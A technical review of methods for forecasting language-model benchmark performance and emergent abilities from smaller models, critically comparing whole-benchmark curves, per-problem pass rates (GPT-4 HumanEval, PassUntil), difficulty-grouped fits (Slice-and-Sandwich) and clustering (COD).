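The table lists the errors of curves that use compute alone. The figures from Ruan and colleagues and from Pimpale and colleagues are root-mean-square errors and the others are plain averages, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Backtest | Models fitted | Extrapolation distance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, average of many tasks | Several families | 10 | 6 points |
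| Owen, single tasks | Several families | 10 | 18 points |
| Ruan and colleagues, two language tasks | Many families, mostly low scores | Up to about 450 | 11 and 14 points |
| Ruan and colleagues, two arithmetic tasks | Many families, some on the rise | Up to about 1,800 | 25 and 35 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues, six benchmarks | Many families, older releases | Varies, split by date | 12 points |
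| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | One recipe, above the floor | Up to 6.7 | 2 points |

Any two of these tests differ in more than one respect. The Apple test had a single recipe, models above the floor and the shortest extrapolation of any test with a stated range, so its 2-point error can't be credited to any one of these features. Owen's comparison is the closest to a controlled one, and it suggests that forecasting a single task instead of an average can triple the error. The floor doesn't explain every large error. The forecasts in the arithmetic rows included some models on the rising part of the curve and still did worst, probably because the model families were so different and the extrapolation was so long.

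The single curve is hard to beat for a developer with a consistent training recipe and a benchmark on which small models already score above chance. It has two parameters and takes seconds to fit. It needs only each model's overall score, which developers often publish, whereas answers to individual questions are harder to get. If a question-level method needs 100 attempts at every question, it multiplies the compute needed to test the small models by 100.

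Fitting a single curve doesn't require many models either. Ruan and colleagues got similar forecasts from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget. When a curve's average error is 2 points, even a perfect question-level forecast could reduce it by only 2 points.

Whole-benchmark curves leave more room for improvement over longer extrapolations. In a thousandfold extrapolation on the Delphi models, for example, a single sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low. They leave even more room on tasks where every small model scores at the floor, because the overall score then gives a forecaster almost no useful information, while the individual questions might give some.

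## Per-problem pass rates: the GPT-4 HumanEval forecast and PassUntil

In the imaginary benchmark, repeated attempts at the hard items revealed a rise that single attempts missed. Two early projects used pass rates, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, to make forecasts for real models. OpenAI used them to forecast GPT-4's coding ability, and a group centred on Tsinghua University then published a full procedure called PassUntil. The models are long out of date, but both projects show the uses and limits of repeated attempts in forecasting.

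### HumanEval and the GPT-4 curve

Both projects used HumanEval, a coding benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. An answer is correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic tests, which average about eight per problem. Guesses almost never pass, and a computer can grade a thousand attempts without human help. The problems vary widely in difficulty. The paper shows three on which its 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, had pass rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

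OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the forecast. OpenAI measured pass rates for smaller models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets of difficulty, according to how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast for a bucket came from a power law:

−(1/n) · Σⱼ ln pⱼ(C) = α / C^k

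Here n is the number of problems in the bucket, pⱼ(C) is the rate at which a model trained with compute C passes problem j, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The right-hand side is the same as in the Apple team's formula, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, whereas Apple took the logarithm of the average score.

If each problem follows a curve −ln pⱼ = αⱼ / C^k, with its own difficulty αⱼ but the same k, then the average of −ln pⱼ follows the same law, with α equal to the average of the αⱼ. Averaging easy and hard problems together therefore doesn't change the type of curve, as it would with ordinary scores.

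However, a forecaster can't convert the average logarithm into a benchmark score without knowing how widely the pass rates vary. On the three Codex problems, the ordinary average is 36%, but converting the average logarithm back into a percentage gives only 9%. Sorting problems into buckets of similar difficulty narrows the gap between the two figures.

### Why one zero spoils the average

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a model fails every attempt at even one problem in a bucket, the bucket's average log pass rate is also minus infinity, however well the model does on the other problems.

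*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a measured pass rate of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. A model with a true pass rate of 1 in 5,000 has a 96% chance of failing all of its first 200 attempts. The forecaster could replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number is arbitrary and can change the result a lot. If 5 of the 25 problems in a bucket have no successes, replacing the zeros with 1 in 1,000 gives a typical pass rate (the average logarithm converted back to a rate) 2.5 times as high as replacing them with 1 in 100,000.

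OpenAI avoided this issue by using only problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of attempts. This is presumably why the 15 hardest problems, 9% of the benchmark, are missing. These problems matter most for forecasting emergence because small models show the least sign of ability on them.

Keeping only solved problems can also introduce a bias. Suppose a small model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 5,000. 82% of the time, it fails every attempt and the forecaster drops the problem. In the other 18% of cases, the measured pass rate is at least 1 in 1,000, which is at least five times too high. The weakest models then look better than they are, and the fitted curve is too flat. More attempts reduce the bias, but OpenAI didn't publish how many it used.

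### How the GPT-4 forecast fared

OpenAI recorded its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. Shortly after training started, OpenAI separately forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, without using partial results from GPT-4's run. Like Marin's, both were real forecasts rather than backtests.

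The loss forecast was very accurate. For HumanEval, OpenAI plotted only the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4 landed very close to the curve. This bucket was easier to forecast because OpenAI could accurately measure the pass rates of several smaller models on it. OpenAI writes that the forecasts for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, but gives no error figures for them. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

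OpenAI doesn't explain why its forecast missed on the easiest bucket. One possibility is that the formula assumes pass rates will approach 100%, which they won't if a problem has a faulty test or an unclear description. Another is regression to the mean, since OpenAI sorted the problems by the smaller models' results.

OpenAI also published no forecast of the overall HumanEval score, which turned out to be 67%. It established the narrower but still impressive result that average log pass rates can follow a simple law over a thousandfold extrapolation, on problems that small models already solve sometimes.

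### Sampling until a success

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the details that OpenAI left out of its account. The model attempts each problem repeatedly until r of its answers have passed an automatic check. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2, so an easy problem needs only a few attempts, while a hard one may need thousands.

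Suppose a problem has a true pass rate of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, and sampling stops at the first success (r = 1). If that success comes on attempt 4,100, the estimated pass rate is 1/4,100, or 0.024%. With a fixed budget of 200 attempts, the estimate would almost certainly have been zero.

One success is weak evidence, though. The first success takes 5,000 attempts on average, but one time in twenty it comes within the first 256, and the estimate is about 20 times too high or more. It takes more than about 15,000 attempts equally often, and the estimate is then less than a third of the true rate. The high estimates raise the average over many repetitions to 0.17%, more than eight times the true rate. Waiting for two successes reduces that average to about twice the true rate. An estimate with a typical error of 10% would need around 100 successes, or half a million attempts at this one problem.

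The fitted curve uses logarithms, which make the errors proportionally smaller. The true value of −ln p is 8.5, and the two unlucky cases give about 5.5 and 9.6. Errors on different problems also partly cancel when the forecaster averages across problems.

Small models have some measurable ability. In *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, an earlier version of the PassUntil paper, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a 410-million-parameter model on 41 problems from Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that asks for the film described by a row of emojis. The model solved none of the problems with one attempt at each, 2 with 100 attempts, and 31 with 10,000.

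Over ten thousand attempts, a model can also pass some problems by luck. Any answer containing the film's name counted as correct, so a model would very likely pass on a film called *It* without knowing the answer. Hu and colleagues removed nine films whose names are common words, after finding that large and small models had similar pass rates on them. They also removed three date problems that a model could answer by copying from the question. They don't use the method on multiple-choice tests because models can pass those by guessing.

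### The forecast for the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the six smaller models and forecast the largest, using the formula

p(N) = exp(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. This is the Apple curve again, with model size in place of compute.

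They fitted it in two ways. The aggregate fit was a single curve through the average pass rate over all problems. It averages before taking the logarithm, so a pass rate of zero on one problem does not make the logarithm undefined. The other fit gave each problem its own c and α and then averaged the forecasts.

| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | Aggregate fit | One curve per problem |
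|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row gives the paper's best-known result, a forecast with a relative error within 0.05%, or 0.003 percentage points. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because even with 10,000 attempts at each of the 164 problems, chance alone could move the measured score by almost 0.02 points.

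Separate curves did better than the aggregate fit in three of the four tests. Their average relative error was 6%, compared with 12% for the aggregate fit. They did worse on Emoji Movie, where their error was 19% and the aggregate fit's was 9%. All the errors are small in percentage points, and the aggregate fit's largest was 0.9 points.

In the three tests it lost, the aggregate fit predicted too high a score, as the single sigmoid did on the imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items. Hu and colleagues illustrate a similar mixture with two HumanEval problems. On the easier one, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%.

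This test was much easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because it involved a smaller increase in compute. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only 2.5 times the compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The held-out model had also barely begun to show two of the three abilities, those tested by Date Understanding and Emoji Movie. With one attempt at each of the 47 Date Understanding problems, it would get none right about 85% of the time. On both tasks, the method forecast a score near zero from other scores near zero. That is a good test of whether tiny pass rates follow a regular curve, but not of whether the curve can predict a jump.

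### Finer measurement or separate problems?

Repeated sampling accounts for most of the forecasts' accuracy on Date Understanding and Emoji Movie. Single attempts by the smaller models would have produced almost all zeros, which could not have been used to fit a curve. With the pass rates from PassUntil, even the aggregate fit predicted performance to within 9% on both tasks.

The comparison between the two fits comes closer to isolating the effect of separating problems, since both use the same pass rates and formula, but the per-problem fit also uses loss data. Many hard problems had too few successes for a curve of their own, so Hu and colleagues used a continuous metric, the model's loss on a reference answer. They estimated how loss relates to pass rate on the easier problems, then extrapolated the loss on each hard problem to the largest model and converted it into a pass rate. The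 aggregate fit didn't use loss data, so the halving of the average error could come from the separate curves, the loss data or both.

The conversion from loss to pass rate differs between tasks. If a problem had only one acceptable answer, and the model could write it in only one way, the pass rate would be exp(−L), where L is the total loss on that answer. On Date Understanding the fitted relation was close to this, exp(−0.96L). On HumanEval it was exp(−0.22L) for the models trained on code, a much higher pass rate for the same loss. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and the loss on one of them doesn't include the probability that the model writes another.

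Hu and colleagues didn't try the ordinary two-parameter sigmoid, or any aggregate fit to single-attempt scores. OpenAI published no comparison with an aggregate fit, although Chen and colleagues had already found that Codex's HumanEval scores followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of model size. An aggregate sigmoid fitted to the same pass rates might have forecast GPT-4's performance about as well as the buckets did. If the problems share one k, the power law would hold without the buckets, and they were needed only to separate out problems whose pass rates couldn't be measured. The GPT-4 result is therefore good evidence that pass rates can be extrapolated, but it isn't evidence that splitting a benchmark gives better forecasts than fitting it whole.

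### The cost, and the zeros that remain

To prevent endless sampling, Hu and colleagues stopped after 10,000 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 100,000 at each problem from the other tasks. Many problems need far fewer, but these limits allow up to 1.6 million attempts per model on HumanEval and 4.7 million on Date Understanding. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, say this takes too much computation to be practical. In their own test on a 70-billion-parameter model, a pass-rate baseline was off by 5.02 points on average. They also object that the method forecasts results only for randomly sampled answers, whereas many benchmark scores come from answers built by taking the model's most likely choice at each step. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose giving weak models hints, which may take less computation to produce a signal.

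Hu and colleagues tested eight further tasks that require copying an odd pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On three of them, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

On the other five tasks, pass rates rose faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, ln(−ln p) plotted against ln N is a straight line, but here it bent downwards, so a curve fitted to the smallest models would have forecast too little improvement. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these tasks after seeing all the results, and they acknowledge that forecasting such tasks remains unsolved.

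They considered whether long chains of steps could cause the acceleration. If step i succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢ / N^αᵢ), all the steps succeed with probability

p(N) = exp(−Σᵢ cᵢ / N^αᵢ)

As N grows, the slowest-improving step increasingly determines the result, so ln(−ln p) curves in the opposite direction. Under these assumptions, multi-step reasoning makes progress slower than the formula predicts.

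Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several mechanisms for doing the same task, and that the best one at a given size determines the pass rate. A mechanism that starts out weak but improves quickly would take over only in larger models. They found that a curve with two mechanisms fits better, which is unsurprising because it has four parameters instead of two. If they are right, extra attempts by small models would mostly measure the first mechanism more precisely, and the forecast would still miss the point where the second takes over.

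## Easy and hard question groups: the Slice-and-Sandwich test

Repeated attempts don't help on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses will soon pass every question. For these tests, Wu and Lo measured the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the emergence point. It therefore addresses the hard version of the forecasting problem, which is to predict a rise in scores that nobody has yet seen.

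### The score and the groups

Wu and Lo tested 56 models. One of the smallest, Pythia-70m, has a log compute of 20.1, and their plots run up to about 24. They scored each model with a continuous metric of their own, the target-conditioned Brier score:

score = −(1/K) · Σₜ (pₜ − 1)²

K is the number of questions, and pₜ is the probability the model gives to the correct option of question t, rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 100%. A model scores 0 if it is always certain and right, −1 if it is always certain and wrong, and −0.56 if it spreads its probability evenly over four options.

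The ordinary Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, also depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. If a model gives 40% to the correct option, its ordinary Brier score (lower is better) is 0.48 when it splits the rest evenly over three wrong options and 0.72 when it puts the rest on one of them. Wu and Lo saw no reason to call the model more able in one case than in the other, and their score is −0.36 in both.

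Slice-and-Sandwich measures a question's difficulty by its average score over all the models below the cutoff. The questions are then sorted by difficulty and divided into equal groups, ten for displaying the trends and three for forecasting. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each of the three groups contains about 4,700.

### Two trends that cancel

Scores on the easy questions rise with compute, fall, and rise again, while scores on the hard questions fall and then rise. The benchmark average barely moves while the two trends offset each other. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey, describes this as an illusion of stagnation. The average jumps when scores on the easy questions start to rise for the second time. Wu and Lo report versions of this pattern on six benchmarks.

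Two MMLU questions printed in the paper show the early part of this pattern. On a question about which product comes from cacao seeds, Pythia-70m assigns the correct answer, chocolate, a probability of 37%, the larger Pythia-160m assigns it 71%, and the still larger Pythia-1b assigns it 32%. On a question about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%, the same three models assign the correct answer, 7, probabilities of 17%, 4% and 8%.

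Wu and Lo suggest that double descent explains the results on the easy questions. In double descent, a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. The rise comes from overfitting, meaning that the network learns the noise in its training data. This explanation fits Pythia-160m poorly, because overfitting is unlikely with so few parameters and so much data. The compute figure Wu and Lo give for the model implies about 300 billion word fragments of training text, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

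They suggest that distractors explain the pattern on the hard questions. A distractor is an easier task within a question that models may learn first, such as answering a negated question as if it had no "not" in it. The idea comes from *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), which tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on eleven tasks where larger models had previously done worse. On six of the tasks, performance fell and then rose as models grew, which the paper attributes to distractor tasks that only sufficiently large models can avoid.

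Wu and Lo's MMLU example is less convincing. The question asks which way heat doesn't flow, and the correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this option an average probability of 18%, compared with 29% for "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which would be wrong without the negation. All four probabilities are close to 25%, so the models may have been guessing.

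### From two curves to one forecast

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2, a parabola, to the hard group's. A degree-5 curve can rise, fall and rise again, and a parabola can fall and then rise. The forecast for the whole benchmark is the average of the two:

F(x) = ½ · (F_easy(x) + F_hard(x))

Slice-and-Sandwich drops the middle group because its trend is close to the average of the other two. The last step converts the score to accuracy using a straight line fitted to the small models, then adds a constant so that the average forecast for those models is correct. On MMLU and the arithmetic benchmark, the score and accuracy are almost perfectly correlated (0.99 and 1.00), so the conversion should add little error. The correlation is lower, at 0.88, on the questions in Persian.

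The baseline is a sigmoid fitted to the accuracy of the same small models. The cutoffs are at log computes of 22.5 for MMLU, 22.8 for arithmetic and 23.3 for the Persian questions, so the plots allow extrapolation up to about 30, 16 and 5 times the cutoff compute, respectively.

Wu and Lo also tried a simpler method called Hard-Lift. It shifts the hard group's parabola up by a constant so that, at the cutoff, it equals the average score over all questions. The easy and middle groups affect the forecast only through that constant and the conversion to accuracy.

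| Benchmark | Slice-and-Sandwich | Aggregate sigmoid | Hard-Lift compared with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Forecasts the rise | Misses the rise | Better |
| Arithmetic | Forecasts the rise and its acceleration | Decent, but misses the acceleration | Worse |
| Questions in Persian | Better than the sigmoid | Worse than Slice-and-Sandwich | Better |
| Analogical similarity | Forecasts the rise, slightly too high | Flat line | Not reported |

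These verdicts are based on plots, and the paper gives no error figures for either method, so a reader can't tell whether a forecast that "captures" the rise was off by 3 points or by 10. The paper also shows forecasts for only four of the six benchmarks with the pattern.

The sigmoid was likely to lose on most of these tests, because a sigmoid fitted to a flat stretch of scores is nearly flat. Almost any curve that bends upwards after the cutoff will beat it on a benchmark where scores are known to have risen later. Beating the sigmoid therefore doesn't establish whether the small models' answers gave Wu and Lo real evidence of the coming rise or whether their method would have forecast one anyway.

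### Sorting can produce the same pattern

The same small models' scores determine both the groups and the curves, so regression to the mean can create an apparent gap between groups where no real one exists. It could also create the shape of the trends.

Consider three models of increasing size that know nothing and pick a favourite among four options at random. The smallest and largest are cautious, with 40% on their favourite and 20% on each of the others. The middle one is bold, with 70% on its favourite and 10% on each of the others. All three have an accuracy of 25%. Sorting the questions by the models' average score and cutting the list into thirds gives these expected scores:

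| Questions | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | −0.53 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| Hardest third | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.64 |
| All questions | −0.57 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

The easy group's scores rise and then fall, while the hard group's fall and then rise, and the average hardly changes. The bold model's scores vary most, so they largely determine how the questions are sorted. Questions it happened to guess right go into the easy group, and many it guessed wrong go into the hard one.

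If the models are equally spaced in log compute, a parabola through the hard group's three scores predicts −0.13 for a fourth model one step larger. That would be a huge improvement, but the prediction is based entirely on scores the models got by guessing.

The questions printed in the paper suggest that something like this happened. For twelve MMLU questions, Wu and Lo list the probabilities that the three Pythia models gave to every option. Each model's most probable option got an average of 44% from Pythia-70m, 57% from Pythia-160m and 33% from Pythia-1b. Pythia-160m was therefore the most confident, while Pythia-1b, the largest, spread its probability almost evenly.

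Some of the smallest model's confidence may come from rounding. On four of the twelve questions, Pythia-70m gave one option 48% and the other three 17% each. On all twelve, the ratio between any two options' probabilities is close to a whole power of e (about 2.718), as it would be if the model's internal scores were coarsely rounded.

This evidence is limited because Wu and Lo chose the twelve questions to illustrate the pattern, which favours questions on which Pythia-160m gave extreme answers. Sorting with many small models would give each one less influence than in the three-model example, so the effect would be weaker unless the models share guessing habits, as models from one family trained on the same text quite possibly do.

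Some evidence also suggests that the sorting doesn't explain the whole pattern. The held-out models weren't used to sort the questions, and their scores rise in both groups. Wu and Lo didn't find the pattern on three benchmarks without a sudden jump (ARC, HellaSwag and a test of understanding stories), where most groups improved steadily. But small models already know some of the answers on these benchmarks, so the sorting would depend more on real difficulty and less on lucky guesses.

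Two of their other checks fit the sorting explanation at least as well as their own. When they sorted and scored questions by accuracy, the hardest groups stayed near zero, well below chance. They attribute this to distracting questions, but a group of questions that the small models got wrong will score below chance whether or not the questions are distracting. When they computed the score without rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 100%, the declines disappeared from every group on arithmetic and the Persian questions.

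Wu and Lo explain the second result differently. On hard questions, the raw probabilities of all the options are close to zero, so the raw score can't distinguish a model that is guessing from one that assigns more probability to a wrong answer. This is a reasonable objection to the raw score, but it means that the decline, and therefore the cancelling, depends on the choice of metric. Sorting the questions with some of the small models and plotting the trends for the others would help settle the matter.

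### Curves that have to rise

A polynomial always ends in a steep rise or fall, depending on the sign of its leading term. An odd-degree polynomial that starts by rising also ends by rising, while an even-degree polynomial that starts by falling ends by rising. Wu and Lo use odd degrees for the easy questions, where performance improves at first, and even degrees for the hard ones, where it gets worse at first. If the left tails of the fitted curves follow those early trends, both forecasts must eventually rise.

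They describe the degrees as a prior belief about the two shapes. Their appendix says the choice reflects three observations: easy questions improve at first, hard ones decline at first, and both improve past the emergence point. The third observation is a leak, because it gives the forecaster information about the held-out models. Someone who had seen only the small models would not have known that both groups would improve.

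A forecaster also could not safely assume that a declining group will turn round. When *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* retested eleven tasks, performance on four was still getting worse at the largest scale. *Inverse Scaling*, which collected tasks on which bigger models do worse, concludes that because some trends reverse, scaling trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than researchers had thought.

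A good test would be to run the method on benchmarks where no jump followed. Wu and Lo show the grouped trends for the three benchmarks without a jump but report no forecasts for them, so the paper has no measure of false alarms. This matters a great deal because the method's curves are built to rise, and a safety team would learn nothing from a method that predicted a jump on every benchmark.

Degree-5 curves are also very sensitive to noise. Suppose 30 small models are evenly spaced between log computes of 20.1 and 22.5, and each model's group score typically differs from the true curve by 0.01. The forecast from a degree-5 fit then has a standard error of about 0.13 at about three times the cutoff compute and about 0.6 at ten times the cutoff, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 0. For a parabola, the standard errors are about 0.01 and 0.02.

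Averaging the two curves halves the degree-5 curve's contribution, to about 0.06 and 0.3. On MMLU, accuracy and the score change by roughly similar amounts, so these would be accuracy errors of about 6 and 30 points. A degree-5 curve can come close over such distances only with luck or a well-informed choice of degree.

### The missing control

Slice-and-Sandwich uses a finer score than the baseline, fits polynomials instead of a sigmoid, and groups the questions. To find out what the grouping adds, Wu and Lo would have needed to fit one polynomial to the Brier score of the whole benchmark and convert the result to accuracy in the same way, but they report no such test.

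Algebra gives a good idea of what it would have found. Write e and h for the easy and hard groups' scores, and P₅[y] and P₂[y] for least-squares fits of degree 5 and 2 to a set of scores y. Because these fits are linear in the scores,

½ · (P₅[e] + P₂[h]) = P₅[(e + h)/2] − ½ · (P₅[h] − P₂[h])

The left-hand side is the Slice-and-Sandwich forecast before conversion to accuracy. The first term on the right is a single degree-5 fit to the average of the easy and hard groups. Wu and Lo say that the middle group behaves like that average, so this term is close to the missing control. The grouping adds only the last term, which subtracts half the difference between a degree-5 fit and a parabola fitted to the hard questions.

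If the hard questions follow a parabola, the last term is noise that averages zero. The single curve would then make the same forecast on average as the grouped curves, with up to twice the noise. So grouping could make the forecast steadier, but on this assumption it would not reveal a rise hidden in the ungrouped score. If the hard questions don't follow a parabola, the last term changes the forecast systematically, and we would need a test to find out whether the change makes it better or worse.

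Hard-Lift's results may also give less support to analysing questions by difficulty than Wu and Lo suggest. Their account of emergence depends on the moment when the easy questions turn upwards, but Hard-Lift beat the sigmoid on MMLU and the Persian questions without using the easy group's trend. On those two benchmarks, a parabola with the right bend was enough. On arithmetic, where the sigmoid already forecast a rise, the parabola did worse.

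The analogical similarity benchmark is also a problem for the account. Scores on the easiest tenth of its questions had not turned upwards before the emergence point, while scores on the next two tenths had done so long before it. Slice-and-Sandwich still forecast a rise on this benchmark.

### Changing the degrees, cutoffs and groups

Wu and Lo tried polynomials of different degrees. For the easy questions, degree 7 forecast badly. Degree 3 worked about as well as degree 5 on MMLU and arithmetic, but its curve was too flat on the Persian questions. For the hard questions, only the parabola (degree 2) worked, and degrees 4 and 6 failed. They describe this as the usual trade-off between flexibility and noise, and leave the search for better curves to future work.

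The researchers chose the original cutoffs by eye, which requires seeing the held-out scores. Tests of emergence generally have this problem. Because the emergence point is therefore an input, the method doesn't really predict it, although the abstract says it does. The paper also does not measure how far the forecast rise is from that point in log compute.

The paper tests how much the cutoffs matter by lowering each one by 0.2 and then by 0.4. The larger shift removes models within a factor of 2.5 of the visible rise. Most of the forecasts kept their shape, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method doesn't depend on including a few models whose scores have already started to rise.

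The exception was MMLU with the cutoff at 22.3, where the degree-5 version failed. It had worked at 22.5, and Wu and Lo report no failure at 22.1, so the longer extrapolation alone doesn't explain the failure. A small change in the set of fitted models was enough to make the fit fail, as the noise calculation would suggest. On the Persian questions, the degree-3 curve was too flat at every cutoff and became flatter as the cutoff moved down. Neither degree worked in every case, and a forecaster working before the rise would have had no held-out scores to help choose between them.

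The forecasts also changed little with five or seven groups instead of three, but that was almost guaranteed mathematically. With seven groups, the three easiest get degree-5 curves, the three hardest get parabolas, and the middle one is dropped. The average of three degree-5 fits equals one degree-5 fit to the average of the three groups. So the method still compares one easy group with one hard group, each with 43% of the questions instead of 33%.

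### Beyond multiple choice

Wu and Lo acknowledge that many benchmarks with a jump may not show their two trends, and they advise forecasters to use several methods together because any one could give false positives or false negatives. They also tried to extend the analysis to unscrambling words, a task with free-form answers on which a model gets credit only for the exact word.

Finding a suitable continuous metric was difficult. The first candidate counted the edits needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It barely separated easy questions from hard ones, and a "harder" group sometimes scored better than an "easier" one. The second used a separate model's numerical representation of text to compare the meanings of the model's answer and the correct one, and gave zero if the model's answer contained any wrong character.

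The second metric ordered the groups clearly, but scores in all three rose, fell and rose again, and none showed the hard questions' U-shape. The metric was also only weakly related to exact-match accuracy, so Wu and Lo concluded that converting even a perfect forecast of it into a forecast of accuracy would be too noisy to be useful.

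## Clusters of questions: the ByteDance test on a 70-billion-parameter model

When a computer can mark free-form answers, a forecaster can use pass rates and avoid the difficulty Wu and Lo had in finding a continuous metric. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed combined pass rates with grouping in Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD). This method groups items by how their pass rates change across a series of small models, fits a curve to each group and uses the curves to forecast the performance of a much larger model. Unlike Wu and Lo, Xu and colleagues report errors in percentage points, both for COD and for a single curve fitted to the whole benchmark.

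The held-out model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion word fragments. ByteDance also trained eight smaller models, from 122 million to 12 billion parameters, with the same architecture and mixture of data. The published training figures imply about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOPs for the largest of the eight and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for the held-out model, which is 27 times as much compute (the extrapolation distance).

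The test used about 61,000 items from eight benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tests reasoning, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, MBPP tests writing short Python programs, and DROP tests reading. AGIEval and MMLU-pro, a harder version of MMLU, cover many subjects.

### The four stages

In COD, each small model first attempts every item 100 times. An item's profile is the list of its pass rates from the smallest model to the largest. For example, an item that only the two largest of these models ever solve might have the profile 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 31%. Because a model's ability on a single item can fluctuate during training, Xu and colleagues repeat the 100 attempts on snapshots of the model from just before and just after the chosen one, and average the three pass rates.

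The team then grouped items with similar profiles by adapting MeanShift, a clustering algorithm that finds regions where many profiles lie close together. Their version removes any item too far from the centre of its cluster, breaks up clusters that are too small, and runs again on the leftover items until the clusters stop changing. It excludes items that never fit a cluster as outliers, which make up 4% of MMLU-pro but 34% of BBH.

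Next, COD fits a curve to the average score of each cluster:

y(C) = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and a and b determine how the score rises. The constant c sets the upper limit, g + (1 − g)e^(−c), which the curve approaches as C grows. Setting c = 0 gives the Apple team's formula with guessing included.

COD discards a cluster if its fitted a or b is too small, which means its score hardly improves with compute. It also discards a cluster if c is 1 or more, which would mean that even unlimited compute raises the score no more than 37% of the way from guessing to perfect. The remaining clusters contain 94% of the items in MMLU-pro, 77% in MATH and 53% in BBH. COD extends their curves to the target's compute and averages the results, weighting each cluster by its size.

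The last stage converts the forecast for the kept items into a score for the whole benchmark. It plots each small model's full score against its score on the kept items and draws a smooth curve through the points. The curve must pass through 0% and 100% on both scores, which assumes that a model with 0% or 100% on the kept items would have the same score on the full benchmark. Xu and colleagues add one more point from an anchor, a large model whose scores are already known. Their anchor is Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

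All these attempts take little compute compared with training. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark that takes a million word fragments to run once adds 0.002% to the compute used to train the 12-billion-parameter model. A benchmark that needed a hundred times as much text would add 0.2%.

An appendix describes each profile as nine numbers, but the forecasts are based on eight small models. ByteDance trained nine models in all, counting the target, so the ninth number could be a leak of the target's own result. Xu and colleagues state that they kept the target's results out of the profiles to avoid this. The mismatch is a reason to want to see the code, but it isn't evidence of a leak.

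### Why mixed difficulty biases a single curve

The argument for clustering starts from L, a model's loss on the correct answer to an item. As with PassUntil, the item's pass rate is e^(−L) if only one output counts as correct. Xu and colleagues assume that the average loss over a set of items, μ, follows a power law in compute. The set's average pass rate equals e^(−μ) only if the loss is the same on every item.

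But e^(−μ) is the geometric mean of the pass rates, which, as with OpenAI's averaged logarithms, falls below the true score, E[e^(−L)], whenever the items differ. To see by how much, write L = μ + δ, where δ averages zero over the items and has variance σ². For small δ,

e^(−L) = e^(−μ) · e^(−δ) ≈ e^(−μ) · (1 − δ + δ²/2)

Averaging over the items removes the δ term and turns δ² into σ²:

E[e^(−L)] ≈ e^(−μ) · (1 + σ²/2)

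Suppose half the items have a loss of 1 and half a loss of 3, so μ = 2 and σ² = 1. The pass rates are 36.8% and 5.0%, which average 20.9%. The geometric mean is 13.5%, and the corrected formula gives 20.3%.

The theorem printed in the paper instead adds a correction of σ²/(2μ) to e^(−μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the loss. In the example this gives 38.5%, nearly twice the true score. The paper's lemma requires the mean and variance of the pass rates, which are approximately e^(−μ) and σ²e^(−2μ). Dividing that variance by twice the mean gives σ²e^(−μ)/2, which agrees with the derivation above. This error doesn't affect the forecasts, because the curve that COD fits leaves out the correction. The argument for clustering also holds, since either correction disappears when all the items in a cluster have the same loss.

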